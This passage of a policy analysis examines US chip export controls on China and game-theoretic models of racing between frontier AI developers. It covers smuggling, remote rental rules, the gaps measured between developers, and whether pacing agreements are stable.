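A cheaper measure is to help leading developers share information about attacks. They hesitate now because cooperation between competitors can break antitrust law. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) describes a Senate bill that would give them a legal defence for working together in good faith on specific security risks, including distillation. A campaign that looks small to each company may look large once they combine their records, and a follower blocked by one company would find it harder to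 switch to another.

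## Computing power as a limit on followers, and the record of export controls

A follower that has learned a leader's method, or collected answers from the leader's model, still needs chips to train its own. Chips are harder to pass on than ideas, and since October 2022 the American government has limited their export to hold back Chinese developers.

### Why chips are easier to restrict than ideas

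Very few companies can make an advanced AI chip. Nvidia designs most of those on sale, although Google and Amazon also design their own. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, using machines from the Dutch company ASML that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory to supply it with data quickly, and almost all of this memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A government with influence over one of these companies can hold up production of the chips.

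The United States has some influence over all of them. Its export law covers certain goods made abroad with American technology, so a factory in Taiwan may need an American licence to supply a Chinese customer.

Unlike a method, which can be copied for almost nothing, a second chip costs about as much to make as the first. Officials can count chips as they leave the factory, which could also help them check compliance with a treaty. The main weakness of controlling chips is that customers can use a chip without possessing it. A developer in Beijing can rent one in Malaysia over the internet.

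### What a tenfold gap is worth in time

In Epoch AI's spending figures, Anthropic has a tenfold lead over MiniMax and Zhipu. If everyone's compute doubles every six months, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute needs 3.3 doublings, or about 20 months, to reach the leader's current level. If distillation and other copying let the follower do three times as much with each chip, the remaining gap is 3.3-fold, which takes about 10 months to close.

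Most measured lags are shorter still, mainly because of algorithmic progress. The table adds this effect, assuming that the follower learns of better methods immediately.

| Compute gap | Time to close it through growth in compute alone | Lag if methods also improve 3× a year | Lag if methods improve 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 20 months | 11 months | 7.5 months |
| 3.3× | 10 months | 6 months | 4 months |
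| 2× | 6 months | 3 months | 2 months |

The 3.3-fold row gives a lag of four to six months, close to what Epoch AI measures on public tests. This agreement is partly luck, since the doubling time and the threefold saving are both assumptions. The gap in spending also overstates the gap in training runs, because a leader uses many of its chips to serve customers. Alibaba and ByteDance are also richer than MiniMax and Zhipu, and can pay for chips out of the profits of much larger businesses.

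### Rules for chips and for the machines that make them

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the first broad controls on chip-related exports to China. According to *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), exporters would need a licence to send China certain advanced chips or the equipment to make them, and Americans would need one to help certain Chinese chip factories. BIS would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories making advanced chips.

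The first rules restricted a chip only if it both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia therefore designed versions of its chips for China, such as the H800, that exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek trained the base model of R1 on 2,048 H800s. Because Nvidia could sell these chips legally until late 2023, R1 is poor evidence that a stricter rule would have failed.

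BIS closed this opening on 17 October 2023 by dropping the test of data exchange and adding a limit on performance relative to a chip's area (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). It also began to require a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China, so that they couldn't buy through foreign subsidiaries.

In December 2024 BIS made it harder for China to produce its own chips. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) lists new controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software and high-bandwidth memory. BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List. BIS said it aimed to slow China's development of AI that could change warfare and to impair the growth of a Chinese chip industry.

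### The worldwide framework of January 2025

Chinese companies could still obtain chips through third countries. In its last week, the Biden administration announced a framework to prevent this (BIS, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*, 2025). Close allies could buy freely, while most other countries would get a quota, after which BIS would refuse further licences. An American cloud company could get general permission to build data centres abroad if it kept at least half of its controlled chips in the United States and no more than 7% in any one country outside a group of allies. The framework also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, but not of open-weight models.

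The Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply. BIS argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries. BIS promised a replacement, but it took 18 months just to formally remove most of the old rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

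The delay left it unclear which earlier rules still applied. This raised the question of whether Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy Blackwell chips, Nvidia's more recent generation, without a licence (Quartz, 2026). On 31 May 2026 BIS said in guidance that the worldwide licence requirement from 2023 had applied throughout (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

### Reversals on chips made for China

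After the 2023 revision, Nvidia sold China a still weaker chip, the H20. On 9 April 2025 the US government told the company that it needed a licence to export the H20 too. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025). The government began issuing licences in July, but Fortune (2025) reports that Nvidia made no H20 sales to China in that quarter.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much stronger H200. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) put this into effect in January, replacing near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review.

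The rule published in the Federal Register (2026) limits a chip's memory bandwidth and its "total processing performance", or TPP. TPP is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, below the limit of 21,000. The H20's TPP is about 2,400, so the new policy made it possible to export chips with more than six times the TPP.

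Exporters also had to show that American customers would not have to wait longer for their chips, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment. Total shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of what its maker had shipped to customers in the United States. If companies had used this generous cap in full, China would have received one H200 for every two in the United States, a far smaller gap than the tenfold one between Anthropic and its smaller Chinese rivals. But the cap applied to each product separately, and American companies were already buying stronger chips that China could not get.

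Chinese companies never got close to using the full allowance. In August 2026 Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre chips in China in its forecast for the next quarter. On 17 November it announced it would stop shipping its licensed chips there (Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026)). The permission to buy H200s therefore probably helped Chinese developers less than its opponents feared.

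### Smuggling and rented data centres

Chinese developers have other ways to use American chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May that argues for tighter controls, collects several cases. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. According to American officials and news reports, DeepSeek trained a recent model on banned chips. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on controlled chips in Southeast Asian data centres.

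The largest alleged diversion involves Megaspeed, a data-centre company that bought chips from Nvidia. Estimates of its size vary. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of deals worth $12 billion, with some of the chips possibly going to China. A headline beside The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* puts the sales to China at more than $7 billion, while the commentary *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) gives $10 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in early December that the company had broken no trade laws.

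Renting was largely legal, or companies thought it was, because the controls covered the sale of chips and not their remote use. In mid-November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule to change this. Since 19 November, an exporter has needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that were already providing such compute have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion.

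"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, or about 760 H200s. That is little more than a third of the number of chips DeepSeek used to train R1's base model, so the rule should prevent a Chinese company from openly renting enough chips abroad for a frontier training run. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule counts data centres together if their operators link them to work as a single system. However, a company could rent 700 chips in each of ten separate data centres. Small clusters are a poor substitute for a large one in a big training run, but they would be adequate for experiments, which take up most of an AI company's computing budget.

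In June 2026 the department also extended controls to certain advanced AI models themselves, and treated use through an API as a release that needs permission. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, points out that BIS had advised exporters since 2009 that remote use of software was not an export.

### Checking where a chip is

Customs officers can't follow a chip once it has reached its first buyer. A location check would let the seller or the government find out later whether it is still there. A trusted computer in Singapore, for example, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the computer measures how long the reply takes.

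Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has made a round trip of at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Southern China is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. A smuggler gains nothing by delaying the reply, since that only makes the chip look further away. But someone who extracted the secret key could answer from another device, and a slow network could make an honest customer's chip fail the check.

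The Chip Security Act, as its sponsors introduced it in 2025, would require such checks on advanced chips before export and oblige companies to report any chips found in the wrong place. The checks would have helped against the kind of smuggling prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case. They would do nothing about renting, because a chip in Malaysia passes the check even if its user is in Beijing. They also work best on new chips, since older ones may lack a suitable key.

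### The position in December 2026

The Chip Security Act is one of three export-control bills that Congress is trying to pass as part of the annual defence bill. Another, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). BIS already refuses almost all such sales, so the act would mainly stop the president from allowing them, as he allowed sales of the H200. The third, the Match Act, covers chipmaking machines.

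The final text of the defence bill, released on 8 December, included all three bills (AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026)). It still had to go through the House Rules Committee and final votes in both chambers (Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026)). It is likely to pass, since Congress has approved a defence bill every year for more than half a century and both parties support the controls.

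### How much difference the controls have made

Chinese executives say a shortage of chips is holding them back. Anthropic reports that several blame the controls for the shortage, and that one at a large cloud company called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge". Anthropic supports the controls and chose the quotations, but Epoch AI also quotes Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, as suggesting that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Such statements may help to win state support, but they could also put off investors, so they are fairly credible.

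The measured gaps are less clear evidence of whether export controls work. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese developers has not changed much over time, and suggests that this is why the capability gap hasn't either. The gap in the compute used for the largest training runs has grown somewhat, but the best models aren't always those with the most training compute. In Anthropic's view, the controls work and Chinese developers have kept up through smuggling, renting and distillation. But a steady gap would also fit the view that the controls have had little effect.

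China's own production has not made up for the lost imports. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which found that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The percentage could halve without Huawei making less, if its output stayed the same while Nvidia's doubled.

Nvidia's revenue in the first three quarters of its current financial year was about $294 billion (Nvidia). At that rate, 4% of a year's sales, roughly equivalent to Huawei's annual output, is worth about $16 billion. If $10 billion of Megaspeed's chips did reach China, they were worth more than half that output. Closing such smuggling channels may therefore matter as much in the short term as anything Huawei does.

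Even without controls, Chinese developers would probably have had less compute. Anthropic itself writes that these developers lack revenue and capital as well as chips. By Rhodium Group's September estimates, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about 16 times that of Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek combined. American companies' spending on data centres would also have widened the gap under any export policy.

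Nobody has measured how much of the gap the controls caused. If Chinese developers would have had a fifth of the leaders' compute without the controls, and the controls reduced this to a tenth, then the controls would account for a factor of two, which adds two to three months to the lag. A factor of five would add five to eight months.

Nvidia's complaints suggest that the effect is large. Fierce Sensors quotes Huang as saying in 2025 that a Chinese market worth $50 billion was "effectively closed" to American industry. By the same rough conversion, that is about three times the value of Huawei's 2026 output. Huang had reason to overstate the loss, and the figure covers all Chinese customers, not just developers of frontier models. Still, a Chinese developer that could have bought chips on that scale without relying on smugglers would probably be closer to the frontier.

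The controls on chipmaking machines have probably had a clearer effect than those on chips. China began investing heavily in its chip industry years before 2022, so it already wanted to make its own chips. Anthropic argues that Chinese factories can't match foreign ones in the quantity or quality of their chips because they lack ASML's most advanced machines and have little ability to make high-bandwidth memory. Chipmaking machines are harder to smuggle than a few servers because they are enormous and need regular servicing from their manufacturer.

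### The argument that controls buy time

Anthropic mainly argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they closed the loopholes and stopped distillation. It expects such a lead to let democracies set the rules for powerful AI and to make China more willing to cooperate on safety. It also warns that companies in a close race with Chinese rivals would feel pressure to skip safety tests.

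The estimated lead is optimistic. Anthropic cites a study in which tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Under the assumptions in the table above, and without distillation, that gap produces a lag of 8 to 12 months, or about 12 to 14 months if followers also learned of every new method six months late. The lag would reach two years only if more compute also sped up research itself. This is possible, because a company with more chips can run more AI systems as researchers. Epoch AI expects such gains to become important within a few years, and they could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same.

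Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls, since they leave more chips for American buyers. That is a reason to check its figures, but its argument could still be right.

### The arguments against

Critics say that the controls push China to build its own supply chain. When Nvidia warned in August 2025 that it might lose the Chinese data-centre market, shares in the Chinese chipmakers SMIC and Cambricon rose 10.4% and 15.7%, according to Fortune (2025). A ban on foreign chips guarantees local ones a market. But China's effort began long before the ban, and the cloud executive whom Anthropic quotes dismissed the idea that American imports would slow it. Controls on chips alone could well help Huawei over a decade. Controls on chipmaking machines counter this by limiting how many chips Chinese factories can make, whatever the demand.

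Scarce compute also gives developers a reason to use it efficiently. Epoch AI suggests that developers with little compute are more willing to try risky ideas that would save a lot of it, and credits DeepSeek with important innovations of this kind, including the reinforcement-learning procedure behind R1. These savings don't necessarily narrow the gap, because the leaders can copy them and use them on ten times as many chips. Anthropic adds that finding better methods also takes compute, because it requires many experiments.

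Nvidia has been able to bear the lost sales. It lost billions of dollars on the H20, but its revenue in the latest quarter was 103% higher than a year earlier, with hardly any of it coming from China. Huang's other concern is more serious in the long run. He argues that Chinese developers will build AI anyway, and that if they can't use American chips, they will write their software for Chinese ones. Other countries could then adopt the Chinese chips along with the models.

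Finally, the controls worsen relations between the two governments. China objected in July when Congress moved to put the three bills into the defence bill (Chow (2026)). But the US can also bargain with the controls. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on the Entity List, then suspended the change for a year from 10 November as part of a trade deal with China (International Trade Insights (2025)). Frequent concessions like this make it hard for the controls to produce a lasting lead. China also can't be sure how long any restriction will last, so it has good reason to build its own supply even when sales are allowed.

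If the aim is to delay Chinese developers, the case for controlling chipmaking machines and closing the rental loophole is stronger than the case against. The delay would probably be months rather than years, unless AI starts to do much of the research.

### The race the controls don't reach

Export controls do not limit how many chips Anthropic, OpenAI or Google can buy. Anthropic and OpenAI are so close in capability that either could lose its customers to the other by pausing development for three months, even if every Chinese developer were two years behind.

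The controls may even speed up this race slightly. When factories can't make enough chips for everyone, chips that aren't sold to China can go to American companies. BIS made this explicit in January, when it required exporters to prove that sales to China would not delay American orders.

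## Why a leader rarely slows down alone

Suppose two companies as evenly matched as Anthropic and OpenAI are competing for a prize worth 10. Each can develop its AI fast or slowly. If they move at the same speed, they get 5 each. If only one is fast, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. A catastrophe would wipe out both shares, so each company expects to earn

(1 − probability of catastrophe) × its share of the prize

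When both are slow, the probability is 5% and each expects 4.75. The table shows what they expect from speeding up at three levels of danger.

| Danger | Probability of catastrophe (one fast / both fast) | Fast company, slow rival | Slow company, fast rival | Each company, both fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 30% / 50% | 5.6 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Middle | 50% / 75% | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| Highest | 60% / 95% | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

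At the lowest level, a company does better by being fast whatever its rival does. It earns 5.6 instead of 4.75 against a slow rival, and 2.5 instead of 1.4 against a fast one. Both therefore speed up, and each earns about half what it would have if both had stayed slow. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to go slowly won't hold unless someone enforces it.

At the middle level, each company does best by matching its rival's speed. It is stable for both to go slowly or for both to go fast, because neither gains by changing speed alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. The companies need assurance that their rival will go slowly more than they need enforcement, and a little is enough, because going slowly is the better choice once a company thinks its rival is more than 25% likely to do the same.

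At the highest level of danger, a company always does best by going slowly, so no race starts. But companies act on how much danger they believe there is, and they may disagree. A company that believes the danger is at the lowest level will speed up, and a rival that believes it is at the middle level then does best by speeding up too.

The example also assumes that a company loses only its share of the prize in a catastrophe. The people who run it may also care about their own lives and everyone else's. Suppose they count a catastrophe as a further loss of *x*. Even at the lowest level of danger, the game becomes a stag hunt once *x* exceeds 3.4, and going slowly is always better once *x* exceeds 5.5. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from 2026, similarly argues that if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, building alone stops being worthwhile once the probability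 of doom passes 10%.

The leaders' statements leave it unclear whether they think they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when asked if he would advocate a pause that every competitor joined. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed but said it was very hard to get an enforceable agreement. His answer fits a prisoner's dilemma if he thinks companies would break an agreement that nobody enforced, and a stag hunt if he worries only that they couldn't be sure of each other.

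*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that a catastrophe that hits everyone equally cancels out of each racer's calculation, leaving only the fear of coming second. This is right if a company's own speed doesn't affect the risk. For instance, if the probability of catastrophe were 50% whatever anyone did, being fast would always be the better choice. But in the example, a company that slows down reduces the risk to itself as well as to others, so the risk doesn't cancel out. The argument applies best to a company that believes others will build the dangerous system anyway.

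### When companies can see and answer each other

In the example, each company chooses once, but real companies can watch each other and change speed. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that do this continuously. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, a fraction of the companies' top speed. There is no danger while the best AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster can strike at any time and end both companies' profits, and the risk may grow as the AI gets further ahead of safety research. A company's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's AI improves. Since α is larger than β, both earn more if they advance together.

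The outcome depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster occurs once the AI has outpaced safety research. The last column gives the cutoffs for α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½.

| Hazard | What the companies can sustain | In numbers |
|---|---|---|
| below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | only racing | below 0.5 |
| between the two cutoffs | racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| above (1 − *g*)α | only pacing | above 1 |

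The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that the companies get by racing together instead of pacing. The upper cutoff is the extra growth that one company gets by racing when its rival's speed doesn't change. Racing is therefore the only outcome when the danger doesn't outweigh the shared gain, and it can't be sustained when the danger outweighs the private gain.

The middle range resembles the stag hunt, and the upper range resembles the case where slowness always pays. The lowest range differs from the prisoner's dilemma because both companies earn more there when both race than when both pace. When each company can see what the other does and respond immediately, one that speeds up can't keep the larger share of the prize for long. Fudenberg and Koh show that, below the upper cutoff, two companies that are level can sustain pacing exactly when both earn more from it than from racing.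 But the companies count only their own profits, so a race that suits them both may still be terrible for everyone else.

Racing can persist in the middle range even though both companies would prefer to pace. In one of the paper's examples, with a hazard of 0.9, two level companies would each earn 0.40 by pacing forever and about 0.345 by racing forever. A company with a small lead that expects its rival to race whatever happens also gets 0.345 by racing. If it slows down until the rival draws level and then resumes, it gets 0.340. Slowing down alone lowers its payoff by only about 1.5%, but a company that cares only about profit would still keep racing.

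### Hidden progress and distrust

Pacing depends on each company quickly seeing when the other stops. If companies hold new models internally before releasing them, one can race during that delay without its rival knowing. Suppose both are pacing at half speed and release each model six months after building it. A company that secretly switches to full speed gains three months' worth of full-speed progress before its rival notices. The rival then races too, but at equal speed it never closes the gap.

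Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing fails when the danger is low, however short the delay in detecting a cheat. When the danger is moderate, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough, and when it is high, pacing can survive any delay. The delays in AI are not short. OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4, which would have let a cheat in the half-speed example gain about 109 days of full-speed progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each company could shorten the delay by reporting on models before release.

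*Racing to Ruin*, a paper from July, models how far two companies go before they stop, assuming that stopping is permanent. A company continues as long as the next step adds proportionally more to its profits than to the danger. In one example, if capability doesn't affect market share, the companies stop at a capability of about 1.0, where the disaster rate is 0.3. If the more capable company gets a larger share, they may go as far as 3.5, where the disaster rate is 0.8.

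That result assumes each company sees immediately when the other stops. If companies find out too slowly, one that stops first falls behind while its rival keeps adding to the danger. Both may then race until a disaster happens.

Distrust can also keep companies from stopping. When each company thinks its rival is too likely to be the kind that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, slightly faster detection can make things worse, because it lets each company wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. If both wait, neither stops. Only very fast detection solves this, because the company that stops first then loses almost nothing.

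### Why the company behind keeps racing

Even under the pacing strategy in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the leader at first slows down alone. The follower races until it catches up, and then both pace. In this model, danger comes only from the most capable AI, so the follower adds none by catching up, and its profits rise. If the follower caught up more slowly, the leader would have to hold back for longer before they could pace together, and would be less willing to wait.

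A leader that wants pacing must therefore be willing to lose its lead. Gan's equation for a follower's progress, discussed earlier, suggests that losing a six-month lead could take about a year. The leader accepts the loss only if it expects both companies to pace afterwards and its AI isn't too far ahead of safety research. If its AI is too far ahead, waiting is so harmful to the leader that it races on despite the danger.

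A follower's model can be dangerous if its developer takes fewer precautions, or if anyone can download it and strip out the safeguards, so the assumption that followers add no danger is doubtful. A careful leader might make the world less safe by waiting for a careless follower to catch up. This weakens the case for pacing with that follower, but it doesn't give two equally careful leaders a reason to race each other.

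### The contest and the hazard externality

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) divides the incentive to race into two main forces. One is the contest, in which arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize at its rivals' expense. The other is the hazard externality, the part of the danger from a company's speed that falls on others, so the company doesn't take it into account.

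Both forces are present in the two-company example. At the lowest level of danger, a company that speeds up against a slow rival takes 3 points of the prize, worth 2.85 after allowing for the original 5% risk. It then loses 2.0 to the extra risk, and the rival loses another 0.5. The company speeds up because the 2.85 it takes is more than the 2.0 it loses, although together the two companies lose 2.5.

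Gan models three companies during a "takeoff" period, which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. Slowing down gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but the company also spends more months at each level.

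A racing company accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the industry's cumulative hazard, the monthly risks added up, by at least

*N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π

Here *N* is the number of companies, and *r* is the monthly discount rate, a measure of impatience that Gan sets at 0.25%. The prize is a fraction π of the industry's value, here one half. κ measures how much a head start helps. At Gan's value of 0.075, each extra month improves a company's odds against a rival by about 8%. The discount rate is multiplied by *N* because each company bears only one *N*th of the hazard that its own research adds. The second term comes from the contest.

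For three companies, the sum is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every company, one of them wins the prize however fast they all move, and the rule accounts for the whole hazard. A month of delay is then worthwhile even if it lowers the hazard by only 0.25%.

| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
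|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest, hazard externality remains | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule almost halts research at first. The takeoff still ends within six years because compute doubles every six months, giving each company almost 2,900 times as much after 69 months. The last row is politically more realistic, and it leaves the danger at nearly one in two.

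Removing the contest first eliminates 91% of the difference between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the hazard externality eliminates only 39%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A company that counts a third of the hazard behaves as if every gain from speed, including the prize, were three times as large.

### What one company's restraint achieves

Gan then holds one of the three companies at a lower research share and lets the other two respond.

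| Restrained company's research share | Rivals' response (from 50%) | Risk if it acts alone | Risk if all three follow the same limit | Share of the full benefit it achieves alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Restraint by one company still helps, mostly because one fewer company is racing. If the rivals had stayed at 50%, the risk would have fallen to about 61%, so their partial slowdown lowers it by only about 4 more points.

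A company that slows down alone bears the loss, while most of the benefit goes to its rivals. By Gan's formulas, a company that cuts its research share to 0.06% reaches the end of the takeoff about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about one in 80. The whole industry is more likely to survive, and each rival's expected payoff roughly doubles, but the company that slowed down is still about a fifth worse off than if it had raced. Under a common rule, each of the three companies would expect more than three times its payoff from racing.

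A common rule therefore suits all three companies, but it won't enforce itself. At the coordinated pace each would gain by speeding up again, so a voluntary promise to slow down wouldn't last. (The White House accord of September doesn't ask for such a promise, since it sets no limit on speed.)

Rivals may respond more helpfully than Gan's main case suggests. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In this model, a company that convincingly commits to a slower, safer approach leads its competitors to slow down too, and everyone can end up better off (UChicago Harris, 2026).

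In Gan's model of *N* companies, when one company slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each company keeps without winning, and speed up if it is less. For three companies the threshold is 3, exactly the ratio Gan assumes. Nobody has measured the real ratio, so it is unclear whether rivals would slow down if the leader did.

### How far to trust Gan's numbers

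The 75% risk is a judgement that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose *How to pace the US frontier* proposes domestic rules for slowing AI. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a benefit of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The hazard externality then matters more than the contest, on average across the two orders in which they can be removed.

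Gan's model also assumes that racing companies spend 50% of their compute on capability research, and Gan set κ so that this would be their best choice. The results therefore show how valuable a head start would have to be for companies to race this fast, but not whether they do.

This fit fails for takeoffs shorter than about 13 months. When the same danger is spread over fewer months, each month is more dangerous, so finishing sooner avoids more danger, and no value of κ makes 50% a stable choice. Companies still race in these shorter takeoffs. With κ left at 0.075 and a takeoff of 9 or 12 months, they use 95% of their compute for research, the most the model allows.

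The most important assumption for policy is that safety research makes steady progress. Without that progress, in Gan's calibration, slowing down would only add months of exposure, and even a common rule wouldn't slow anyone. A pause is useful only to the extent that people learn something during it that makes the next system safer. Gan's finding that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule is more reliable than any of the percentages.

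### More companies and more risk

Adding companies speeds up the race in Gan's model, because each company has one more rival to take the prize from and bears a smaller fraction of the hazard it creates. Two companies spend 11% of their compute on research and face a 53% risk. Three spend 50% and face 75%, and four spend 95% and face 81%. These figures assume that companies moving at the same pace create the same total danger however many there are. If each newcomer adds its own danger, a company may do less research, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which cover one to five companies.

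Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. When they divide a fixed pool of resources among more companies, each company devotes a larger fraction of its share to speed. Above a critical number of companies, they race even though each expects the technology to do more harm than good. A company that stayed out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. Giving each company more resources reduces the risk of catastrophe if the number of companies is below this threshold, because they devote enough of the extra resources to safety, but increases the risk if the number is above it.

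An earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, shows how a race can erode precautions. Each team has a skill level between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. "Enmity", *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, and μ is smaller than *e* × *n*, the *n* teams all choose

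*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

When μ = 1, the greatest possible advantage in skill equals the advantage from dropping all precautions. The risk of disaster is then as follows.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any skill level | Risk if every team knows every skill level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams and more enmity between them both make disaster more likely. So does information about rivals' progress, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind will cut its precautions to stay ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, information mostly helps companies to pace instead. The results differ because the teams in the first model choose once and can't respond to each other later. Revealing how close the rivals are could therefore do harm if they can't respond to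 each other or agree on limits, while revealing whether each company is keeping to a limit is more likely to help.

### If every company shared everything at once

In Gan's model, full sharing would remove the race without any limit on speed. If every company published each capability finding immediately, all of them would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each company's research would also move every company forward and add to a danger they all face, so each would weigh the whole hazard against the benefit of arriving sooner. The companies would then slow to the pace of the common rule, because going faster would no longer take anything from the others.

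Real open-source releases are far from this. A company that publishes after six months keeps a six-month head start, and it can also keep some research to itself, so part of the contest returns. DeepSeek's openness about R1 didn't oblige OpenAI to publish its own methods. Gan leaves out that published findings also reach foreign companies and anyone who wants to misuse them. If only some companies share, or they share only some findings, this may help followers without slowing the leaders.

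The result also counts against policies that hold followers back, because such policies make a lead more valuable. Secrecy and limits on distillation may be worthwhile for security, but they move the companies away from the conditions under which Gan's race disappears.

### The case for racing

Racing may do little harm if the danger is small. In the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites, the median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10%. If the probability of catastrophe in the two-company example were 5% at any speed, each company would earn 4.75 whether both were fast or both slow, and customers would get better AI sooner if both were fast.

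Companies' willingness to race is poor evidence that the danger to everyone else is small. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors would accept a higher risk. Speed may also create danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that it leaves less room for careful development and gives society less time to adapt.

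During a delay, people also die of diseases that a more capable AI might have helped to cure. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Bostrom concludes that if only the interests of people alive now are considered, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many of Bostrom's calculations, the best strategy is to develop the AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

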